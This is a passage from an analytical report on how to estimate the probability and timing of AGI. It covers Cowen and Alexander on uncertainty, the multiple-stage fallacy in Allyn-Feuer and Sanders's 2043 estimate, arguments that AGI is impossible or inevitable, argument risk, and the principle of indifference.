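A lack of evidence can also count directly against a claim, if the claim would probably have produced evidence by now. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had managed any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage as of September 2026. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person had thought it 50% likely that AGI had already arrived. She also thinks there would be a 60% chance that some system had visibly completed one of the tasks if AGI had arrived, and a 20% chance if it hadn't. Finding that none has done so is then half as likely if AGI is here (40%) as if it isn't (80%), so her credence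 should fall from 50% to 33%. The finding is much weaker evidence about AGI in 2045, because a world in which AGI arrives in 2045 could easily look like this one in 2026.

### Cowen's radical uncertainty and Alexander's reply

The best-known dispute about what to conclude from not knowing is about catastrophe. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can predict the longer-term effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody had any real idea what changes the printing press or fossil fuels would bring when they were new. When people predict a high risk that AGI will destroy humanity, he declines to argue on their terms. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely and that catastrophe is one distant possibility among many.

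His best argument is about how people come to be afraid. Destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe, so a person who reasons about the future from scratch can quickly see how everything might be destroyed but struggles to see how it would all work together. He thinks that the longer people argue, the more pessimistic they become, and that they acquire an "illusion of predictability" as they do. If he is right, long chains of argument would produce pessimists whether or not AI was dangerous, so the existence of many such pessimists would be weak evidence that it is.

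Cowen also anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of stability most Americans have known is ending anyway. He thinks the choice is between kinds of uncertainty, and that AI at least offers large benefits. He supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

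In his reply, Alexander names the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. His counterexample is a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, and nobody would find that reassuring.

Alexander says he has trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, and tries several. Perhaps Cowen means that things rarely kill humanity, so our estimate of the chance should stay very low until somebody makes a strong case. But it isn't clear which past events to count. About a hundred major inventions since agriculture have failed to kill everyone, which suggests a rate near 0%. But a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did *Homo habilis*, and by his account the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, which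 suggests a rate near 100%. Anyone who prefers one of these comparisons has to argue for it.

Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. The aliens might want to study us, share their technology, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. On a list of a hundred such outcomes, "the aliens kill all humans" might seem to deserve a probability of 1%. Alexander answers that this assumes the outcomes are equally specific and equally likely. Adding "the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years" would make the list longer without making the aliens any less dangerous.

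The same trick works on the arrival of AGI, and it can produce any answer. A person can list each year from 2027 to 2125 as a possible arrival date, add "later or never", and give each of the hundred items 1%. This makes AGI 99% likely to arrive by 2125. The same person can instead list "AGI arrives by 2125" as one item, add 99 obstacles that might prevent it, and again give each item 1%. This makes AGI 99% likely not to arrive by then. The person's knowledge is the same in both cases. The probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%, but they don't have to be equal.

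Alexander's logic is right, but he is a little unfair to Cowen. The words "Therefore, it'll be fine" are Alexander's. Cowen predicts upheaval, both good and bad, and he argues for going ahead partly because he thinks there is no safe alternative. Alexander answers that point only with a joke about how good American society is at strangling innovation. The weakness in Cowen's argument is a different one. He may be right that each specific scenario is unlikely, but "AI destroys humanity" covers many scenarios, and together they could still be likely, just as a lottery usually has a winner even though each ticket is unlikely to win. To show that the whole collection is improbable, he would need to add up the probabilities or give a general reason to think the total is small.

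Cowen did not soften his view in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), his post about an interview that May. According to the post's summary of that view, the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom for the sake of a risk that is far from certain. It is reasonable to ask people who want restrictions to justify them, but their failure to do so wouldn't show that the risk is unlikely. A jury should acquit a defendant it thinks is 70% likely to be guilty, so an acquittal doesn't mean he is probably innocent.

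This dispute was about the consequences of advanced AI, on which Cowen was agnostic, rather than whether it would come. In the same essay, he called AI a "truly major, transformational technological advance." Two years later, *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* (Cowen and Balwit, 2025) discussed how it would change human life.

Still, much of the dispute carries over. According to Alexander, people had used the safe uncertainty fallacy about the timing of AI for years, arguing that nobody knew when AGI would come and that it was therefore a long way off. He replies that when you have no idea when something will happen, the answer is sometimes "soon". His evidence for this is that GPT-4 "sort of qualifies" as AGI, which depends heavily on the definition, but the point about the inference doesn't need the example. It also cuts the other way, since "sometimes soon" doesn't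 mean "probably soon". A person who says that nobody can predict AI has given no reason to expect AGI by 2030, or to expect it after 2100. (Alexander adds that total ignorance about a claim should mean a credence of 50%, which is more contentious.)

Cowen's warning about the illusion of predictability also applies here. People can convince themselves of a detailed path to AGI as easily as a detailed account of why it can't be built.

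### Multiplying many steps

One way to estimate the probability of a possible outcome is to list everything that has to happen first. If ten things must all happen, and each has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%. At 90% each, it is 35%. For the outcome to be more likely than not, each step needs a chance of more than 93%. So a person could think every step likely and still be right to think the outcome very unlikely.

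Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders use this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time and has done well in several forecasting contests. They wrote the paper for a competition that defined AGI as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They interpret this as doing most human work for under $25 an hour, robots included. This definition is much stricter than the one in this report, since it excludes an AI that matches people at every cognitive task but costs $1,000 an hour.

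Each percentage in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. The running product is worked out from their figures.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Robots are cheap, good and plentiful | 60% | 2.3% |
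| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Most of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's pessimism comes from the first five steps, which are about technology. They put the chance that all five succeed at about 1%, and the chance of avoiding all five possible derailments at 38%. They invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and predict that readers will find it difficult to get above 10%. A reader who accepts all their figures for derailment needs to give each technological step only about a 77% chance to reach 10%. That is far more optimistic than their own estimates, but it isn't absurd, especially for later steps once the earlier ones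 have succeeded.

This method risks the multiple-stage fallacy, and *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a famous example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Trump had to get through six stages, and Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. A low forecast in August may have been reasonable, since the nomination surprised many people. The mistake was to assume that Trump's chance at the fifth stage would still be no better than 50% after he had passed the first four.

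An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 45% chance. Considered on its own, every step has a 70% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 2.8%. But the true chance of completing all ten is about 30%, because there is a 50% chance that AGI is easy, and in that case all ten steps succeed about 60% of the time. Once five steps have succeeded, AGI is almost certainly easy, and the chance of the sixth has risen from 70% to about 94%.

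Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks that knowing about this problem isn't enough to avoid it. He warns that when people imagine the early steps have succeeded, they don't change their minds as much as they would if they saw it happen. People also dislike giving probabilities such as 95%, which sound overconfident. Anyone who sticks to moderate figures can make the probability of nearly anything approach zero by dividing it into more stages. Someone who gives a cautious 70% to each of ten steps ends up 97% sure that the outcome won't happen.

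Yudkowsky concludes that people should abandon the method. That seems too strong, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the opposite error, in which people fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events and so overestimate the probability of the whole chain. The difficulty is in choosing steps that are necessary and judging each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

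Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of this objection. They concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but deny making the usual mistakes. They argue that their steps are generic enough to allow alternative routes, and that each percentage assumes the earlier steps succeeded. For example, they expect a world on course for AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than we do today. They also expect it to face a higher risk of war and regulation, so assuming success can lower a later probability as well as raise it.

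A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, arguing that success in one area can make up for failure in another. If algorithms turn out to be much more efficient than the brain, for instance, AGI will need far less computing power. The commenter compared the estimate to saying that the sum of five uncertain quantities has a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, because each of the five has to be above average. The chance is actually one half (if high and low values are equally likely), since a high value for one quantity can offset a low value for another. Sanders replied that he and his co-author hadn't made this error. The commenter withdrew some of the criticism after noticing that the paper does consider AI more efficient than the brain.

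Sanders and the commenter still disagreed about particular steps. The commenter thought that AI could learn quickly by running tens of thousands of copies in parallel. Sanders answered that this works for a game such as Go, which a computer can simulate perfectly, but that self-driving cars have to learn on real roads and were learning more slowly than teenagers. Still, he was fairly open to raising the 40% for this step. Raising it even to 100% would lift the total only from 0.4% to 1%. The 16% for cost matters more, and it was also the estimate the commenter doubted most. Raising both to 80% would lift the total to 4%.

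*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing alternatives can inflate a probability. Suppose someone lists ten routes to AGI, such as larger language models, simulated brains and new kinds of chip, and gives each a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But the routes may share an obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power, and then they will tend to fail together. Optimists may also hesitate to give any route 0.5% because it sounds dismissive, just as pessimists hesitate to give any required step 95%.

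### Preparing for something unlikely

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast substantially higher chances of AGI for the years after 2043, but even someone who never went above their 0.4% estimate could consistently want to prepare for it. Whether to prepare also depends on what preparation would require and what it would save. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust such estimates, agree that a 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a few decades would be high enough to make the risk a top priority.

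Suppose a city council puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10%. For $2 million, it can set up a retraining scheme that would save the city $50 million if AGI arrived by then, and nothing otherwise. The expected saving is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million, so the scheme is worth funding even though the city probably won't need it. It would be worth funding at any probability above 4%, so a councillor can vote for it without claiming that AGI is likely.

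A city might also refuse to prepare even though it thinks AGI is likely. If the scheme cost $30 million, a city that gave AGI a 55% chance should turn it down, since the expected saving would be only $27.5 million. And the mere possibility of AGI isn't enough to justify even the $2 million scheme. At a probability of 0.1%, AGI is still not ruled out, but the expected saving is only $50,000, so the city should keep its money.

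## Arguments that it cannot be built or is bound to come, and the chance that they are wrong

If a council gives AGI a 10% chance, some people will tell it that the figure should be zero because nobody can build such a machine, and others that it should be close to 100% because somebody is bound to. A sound argument for either view would let the council stop estimating, but the arguments address different questions. One might show, for instance, that present methods won't produce AGI, without settling whether it can exist or when it will come.

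### Building before understanding

The most familiar argument for impossibility is that nobody understands how intelligence works, and nobody can build a thing without understanding how it works. The first premise is roughly true. If both were true, AGI would have to wait for a theory of intelligence, so present methods wouldn't produce it and it wouldn't come soon. But AGI could still be possible, since somebody might find the theory.

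The usual counterexample to the second premise is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of how much work an engine can get out of heat, but he still treated heat as a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones. Physicists didn't work out the laws of thermodynamics until around 1850. So for more than a century, engineers built and greatly improved steam engines while the leading theories of heat were wrong. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, similarly argues that people build both steam engines and computers without being able to analyse either completely in mathematics.

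Newcomen didn't need to know what heat was, but he did know which physical effect to use. Experimenters in the previous century had shown that the atmosphere presses on everything and will push into a vacuum. In his engine, steam condensed inside a cylinder and left a partial vacuum, and air pressure drove the piston down.

With the atomic bomb, theory came first. Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, physicists explained the result within weeks, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. It is hard to see how anyone could have built one by tinkering. Without the theory, nobody would have spent years separating one kind of uranium from another, and too small a piece of uranium doesn't produce even a small nuclear explosion for an inventor to improve on. Even with the theory, understanding was incomplete. *Probing the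 Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a bomb expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons yielded 15 because its designers had neglected lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

The important difference between the two cases is probably whether a partial success is visible. An engine that works badly still pumps some water, so its builder can change a valve and see whether it pumps more. So far, the development of language models looks more like that of the engine, since developers have found abilities they hadn't planned for and kept whatever worked. Trial and error may be enough to reach AGI, or AGI may need some component that shows no benefit until it is complete, in which case tinkering won't find it. The claim that understanding must come first is therefore false as a general rule, but nobody knows whether it is true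 of AGI. The lack of a theory clearly does make the date harder to predict, because people who build by trial and error can't say how many trials are left.

### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a more specific reason for doubt. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that most human skill is know-how that people can't put into words. An experienced driver changes gear without consulting rules, and if asked for her rules, she will recite the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. The AI programs of Dreyfus's day consisted of facts and rules that programmers had written down. He reasoned that no list of rules could reproduce a skill that isn't made of rules, and that a longer list wouldn't help because each rule needs further rules about when to apply it.

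He was largely right about those programs. The best reply is that computers can also learn things nobody has spelled out. A neural network adjusts millions of internal numbers in response to examples, and it can learn to recognise faces although nobody can state the rule for doing so. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that part of his criticism did not apply to neural networks. He still doubted that they would generalise as people do, because he thought people's sense of what is relevant depends on having a human body and human needs.

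A second reply is that a machine may match a human skill without working the way a person does. Dreyfus thought chess masters mostly see good moves instead of calculating them. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

Dreyfus's original argument answered the question about present methods only for the methods of 1972. His later version, about bodies and needs, would show, if sound, that a program on a server can't learn everything people can, though a robot that grew up among people might. The argument still has some force, because driving, which LeCun's teenager learns in about 20 hours, is exactly the sort of skill Dreyfus had in mind.

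### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that AGI is impossible "for mathematical reasons". Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. The university's announcement, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), conveys how sure they are with the words "not by 2025, not ever!" Saba (2022), in a review with the same title as the book, thinks theirs may be the strongest argument yet against AGI.

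Rapaport, Smith's colleague at Buffalo, sets out the argument in steps. The human brain is a complex system. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to predict its behaviour. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence. If this argument is sound, AGI cannot exist, at least on a computer, and that also answers the other three questions.

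They use "complex system" in a fairly technical sense. The behaviour of such a system depends on more of its past than the last step or two, averaging over time and space loses important information, and small errors in a model of it grow exponentially. Rapaport is willing to grant that the brain is such a system, and he concentrates on the other two premises.

Rapaport notes that the claim that nobody can model such systems could mean either that we know no mathematical method that would work or that no such method can exist. The conclusion requires the second meaning. Landgrebe and Smith give the halting problem as an example of the impossibility they intend. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one could. But Rapaport finds no proof of that kind in their book.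 Landgrebe and Smith describe the limits of existing mathematics at length and concede that mathematicians will discover new types of model. They then say that the discovery required here would be a revolution that leading figures have ruled out, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Experts before Newton and Leibniz might have ruled out calculus with equal confidence. A reviewer for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, who had looked for the best book-length case against imminent world-ending AI, came away much less convinced than Landgrebe and Smith would like. The reviewer considers it an open question whether any mathematics can fully model complex systems.

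The premise about emulation is weaker still. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which means producing the same results by any method, from emulating it, which means going through the same internal steps. AGI requires only simulation, and only approximate simulation, since people themselves vary a good deal in what they can do. Similarly, a computer model of the atmosphere diverges from the real weather within a few weeks because its errors grow, but it goes on producing realistic storms and dry spells. The problem that Landgrebe and Smith describe would arise for someone trying to predict what one particular person will think next Tuesday, but building a machine that thinks competently doesn't require such predictions.

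They answer that an AGI would have to act in a world full of complex systems, where inexact predictions aren't good enough. For self-driving cars, they ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof. But human drivers are not that reliable, and people get through a complex world with very partial models of it, so human-level intelligence can't require a standard that strict.

### A proof about learning from data

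Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a far more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant a lot of what Landgrebe and Smith deny. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody could find it in practice by learning from data.

Dr. Ingenia is an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many examples as needed, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it, written as a string of zeros and ones. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. To succeed, Ingenia only needs a non-negligible chance of finding a program, below a certain size, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would.

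Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the situation's length, such as its square or its cube. If the number of steps instead doubles with every extra digit, it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe before a situation is 300 digits long. Such a problem can be solved in principle, but real computers can solve only the smallest cases.

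The proof connects Ingenia's task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. In that problem, someone receives samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and must decide which of two cases holds, with a guarantee that one of them does. Either some small, fast program predicts the answers perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could use it to learn a program from the samples, then test that program on fresh ones. The first case holds if the program beats guessing, and the second almost certainly holds if repeated attempts all fail. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

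Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI people build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that present systems are "decoys" whose differences from us show up under rigorous testing. They are arguing against the claim that AGI is inevitable and close. If they are right, learning from human data won't produce AGI, and AGI won't come soon unless another method produces it. Their argument doesn't settle whether AGI can exist.

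Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the theorem isn't about human behaviour. The contradiction follows only if Ingenia's method works on whatever samples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and those may have nothing to do with people. So the proof only rules out a method that could learn practically any pattern a computer can generate efficiently, and computer scientists have known for decades that no method can do that. Human behaviour is far less arbitrary. A record of people's chess moves, for example, has to follow the rules of chess. A method might learn patterns like these quickly and fail on others that never occur in human life.

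He shows the flaw by applying the proof to a different task. If one replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, every step stays the same, but the conclusion becomes that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks learned to do years ago. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The proof might be repaired by showing that human behaviour includes enough unlearnable procedures to be unlearnable as a whole. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, and some of these scramble information so thoroughly that nobody could learn to predict the result from examples. Guerzhoy considers this possibility and gives the extreme example of a person who enciphers messages with a secret random key. No machine could learn to predict the ciphertext, but this failure is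 not very interesting, because no other human could predict it either. Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and showing that the unlearnable parts matter.

The objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. The theorem is also about behaving as a human would, mistakes included, while AGI only has to match people's abilities. But the conclusion of a failed proof may still be true. Guerzhoy says that nobody has shown human behaviour to be feasible to learn, and that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

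### LeCun's narrower claim

Yann LeCun's argument is about language models, though commentators sometimes list him with the people who think that AGI is impossible. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, interprets him as arguing that human-level language requires a world model, which language models don't have. A world model is an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system work out what would happen next. LeCun proposed another route to machine intelligence in his 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

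Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit the sceptic alleges. A sceptic may say that no computer could do the task, that it would take too long, that a language model couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data, that such a model lacks the capacity to represent it, or that human language isn't computation at all. He classes LeCun's argument as one about learning. Large enough networks can in principle represent a world model, so the dispute is about whether training on text will give them one. He finds that a surprising number of other sceptical arguments are also claims about learning.

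If LeCun is right, present methods will not produce AGI, as long as "present methods" means language models trained on text. The length of the delay would then depend on how soon somebody makes another method work, which we can't infer from his argument. The best reply to him is that text contains a great deal of indirect information about the world, and that developers can add pictures, video or practice at tasks if text isn't enough. Tests can settle much of this dispute, so it is easier to resolve than the one about complex systems.

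### Arguments that it is bound to come

People who think AGI is inevitable usually begin with the brain. Humans have general intelligence, and the human brain is a physical object that weighs about three pounds and uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. It arose through a natural process, without any understanding involved, so another physical system with the same abilities can hardly be against the laws of physics.

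This is a strong argument that AGI can exist, but it needs one more premise, because a brain shows what living tissue can do and the AGI that companies are pursuing would run on computer chips. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer cites a principle that would supply the premise: if quantum mechanics is sufficient to describe reality, a quantum computer can emulate any physical process. Most people who accept the argument assume only that ordinary computers can reproduce the parts of the brain's activity that matter for intelligence. That is plausible, but some people deny it, including the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks that human mathematical insight goes beyond what any such machine can do.

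The brain argument shows much less about whether anybody will build AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who remarked that flying pigs are also possible in principle. But Guerzhoy argues that if it were computationally intractable for any physical process to produce beings with human-level language, then either their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely or a very widely held assumption in computer science is false. It seems easier to believe that producing them isn't so hard.

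He acknowledges, however, that our existence is weak evidence that producing intelligence is easy, because only planets where intelligence has evolved have anyone to ask how hard it was. Even if it evolves on just one planet in a trillion, the people there will find that it evolved on theirs. Natural selection also had hundreds of millions of years and an entire planet to work with. Engineers have much less of both, though they can aim for intelligence deliberately and copy from the intelligence that already exists.

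Even if advanced AI is possible, it is inevitable only if people will keep trying until they succeed. Saying that they will is a prediction about wars, laws, money and what people will want. At most, it supports the conclusion that advanced AI will arrive eventually, without giving a date.

People use trends to predict a date. Models have kept improving on many tests, sometimes abruptly, as with Astra's jump on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The argument is that if the improvement continues, AI will match people at virtually everything by some particular year. If the argument is sound, it answers the question about timing. It also answers the question about present methods if those methods are sustaining the trend.

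The argument from trends has two weak points. First, it assumes that the trend will continue. The trend depends on companies spending more each year on chips, electricity, data and researchers, and that spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. New ideas can keep a trend going when old ones run out, as they have in other technologies, but nobody can plan when they will come. Past forecasts from trends have a mixed record. Second, the argument assumes that reaching the human level on the chosen measure means reaching AGI. Machines could reach that level on every test anyone has thought to plot and still be unable to do a good part of what people do.

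Van Rooij and colleagues add that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must provide a procedure for finding it in a realistic amount of time and prove that the procedure would work. That standard is too strict, because we are rightly sure of many things without proof, and a trend that has held for years is some evidence that it will hold next year. But a trend can only support calling AGI likely, not inevitable.

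### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that a reader finds one of these arguments convincing all the same. She still has to allow for the possibility that it contains a mistake she hasn't noticed. Ord and colleagues call attention to this in connection with disasters. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, it has really given the chance on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The chance that the reasoning is unsound may be far greater than one in a billion. We can call this argument risk. For any claim X, the full probability is

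P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report that looks solid has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The second half of the formula then contributes one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's own figure, so nearly all of the danger comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

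When an argument claims that something is impossible, the first half of the formula is zero. Suppose our reader is 90% sure of an impossibility proof and would give AGI a 50% chance if the proof turned out to be flawed. Her credence in AGI should be 0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, which is low but far from "never". To lower it to 0.1%, she would have to be at least 99.8% sure of the proof.

The same calculation can lower confidence that AGI is coming. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 95% chance of arriving by 2045 if the present trend holds and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and gives the trend a 60% chance of holding. His credence should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 69%, but people who argue from trends often quote the 95% as though it were the answer. Even if he had a seemingly watertight proof that AGI must come, was 90% sure the proof was sound, and would put the chance at 50% without it, his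 credence should be only 95%.

Ord and colleagues collect what evidence there is on how often published arguments fail. In a database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions are for honest mistakes rather than misconduct, and many flawed papers are never retracted, so they treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have every reason to be careful.

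Their most instructive case is from physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, its safety report relied on the fact that cosmic rays, often with more energy than the collider's particles, had struck the Moon and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, since nobody could have observed its destruction. (The same problem arises with the evolution of intelligence.) They corrected the calculation and still found the risk to be tiny. So the report's argument was seriously flawed, but its conclusion was true, as far as anyone can tell. This is why the formula must include the probability of the outcome if the argument is flawed, which isn't automatically 100% or zero.

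An argument that AGI is impossible is unlikely to have a better record than these. Our reader's 99.8% allows for a flaw rate of 1 in 500, which is near the bottom of the range for retractions alone, and the science behind arguments about minds is much less settled than biomedicine. Someone who calculates what machines can never do is in a position closer to Lord Kelvin's when he estimated the age of the Earth. He worked from the physics of cooling bodies and arrived at 20 to 40 million years, but the true age is about 4.5 billion. Radioactivity, which produces additional heat, hadn't been discovered, so he couldn't have found the mistake by checking his arithmetic.

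Ord and colleagues advise assessing an argument's background theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations separately. In van Rooij and colleagues' proof, the underlying theory of computation is sound, and Guerzhoy accepts that the derivation is valid if the data may follow any pattern. He disputes the model, which uses "any pattern" to represent human behaviour. A mathematician who checked every line could therefore be 99.9% sure of the theorem without being justified in the same confidence about AGI.

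The "if flawed" figure is a guess. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that it is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and they think we have very little idea of its value for particle colliders. But leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero, which is a worse guess. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), for example, recounts that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a collider would cause a black-hole disaster, and nobody is that sure of any argument.

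*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a more practical defence of using rough and disputed probabilities. The defence is that someone who has to choose has no alternative, since doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

The less sure someone is of an argument, the more their answer depends on their guess about how likely AGI is if the argument is flawed. If our reader is 90% sure of her impossibility proof, any guess between 20% and 80% leaves her with a credence between 2% and 8%. To get down to 0.1%, she would have to think that AGI has only a 1% chance even if the proof is worthless, which means she was very doubtful before she read it. The man with the trend is only 60% sure of his argument, so varying his guess of 30% between 10% and 60% moves his answer from 61% to 81%.

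Several arguments together can justify more confidence than one, provided that they don't share a weakness. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers, each covering the possibility that the ones before it were wrong. First, any black holes should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that did visible harm. Third, if that argument failed too, dangerous black holes would have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

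Landgrebe and Smith's argument against AGI and that of van Rooij and colleagues both require AGI to resemble human beings closely, in the workings of the brain or in behaviour. Both therefore fail if a machine can be as capable as a person without that resemblance. If each argument had a 20% chance of being right and the two were independent, there would be a 36% chance that at least one was right. Because they share an assumption, the second adds much less than 16 percentage points to the first. A sceptic also has to estimate how likely AGI would be if all the arguments against it failed, and cannot get that number from the arguments themselves.

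## Getting a probability from very little information

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander thinks that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50%. His example is the question "are bloxors greeblic?" The words are nonsense, so nobody can have evidence either way. He adds that anyone who prefers another figure is no longer relying on uncertainty alone and has to argue for it.

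The usual reason for choosing 50% is symmetry. A person who gave 30% to "bloxors are greeblic" would have to give 70% to "bloxors are not greeblic", although she has no more reason to believe the second statement than the first. If the same reasoning applied to AGI, a sceptic who said that nobody has any idea whether it will arrive this century would have to give it a 50% chance, which is probably far more than he had in mind.

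### The principle of indifference

Alexander's rule is a special case of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to expect one over another. It works well for guessing which of three doors hides a prize. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, but he had reservations about it because the probabilities depend on how someone lists the alternatives.

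"AGI arrives this century" gets 50% if the only other alternative on the list is "it doesn't", but 25% if the list is "this century", "next century", "later" and "never". This is called the partition problem, because a partition is a complete list of alternatives that exclude one another. The philosopher John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, illustrates it with a case from Keynes. Suppose you have not seen a book's cover. You have no more reason to expect red than not-red, so red gets one half. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get one half, so the three probabilities add up to 150%.

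Dividing the possibilities as finely as possible, and giving equal probabilities only to the smallest pieces, fixes this problem in some cases but not all. It works for two tossed coins, where "one head" covers two of the four smallest cases and "no heads" covers one. But Norton points out that it works because of how people toss coins. If a collector displays two rare coins, she may well want to show one of each side, in which case "one head" is nearly certain. Many things also have no smallest pieces. One can divide a century into decades, days or seconds, and then divide the seconds further.

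Assigning equal probabilities to equal intervals doesn't help either, because someone still has to choose which quantity to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a factory that makes cubes with sides up to one foot long. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube has faces smaller than a quarter of a square foot, so if all areas are equally likely, the chance is 1/4. Its volume is also below an eighth of a cubic foot, so if all volumes are equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

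Forecasts of AGI have the same problem. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within ten years and researchers double the computing power they use every year. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year will give the first five years a 50% chance. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to arrive with each unit of computing will give them about 3%, because researchers will use only 31 of every 1,023 units of the decade's computing in those years.

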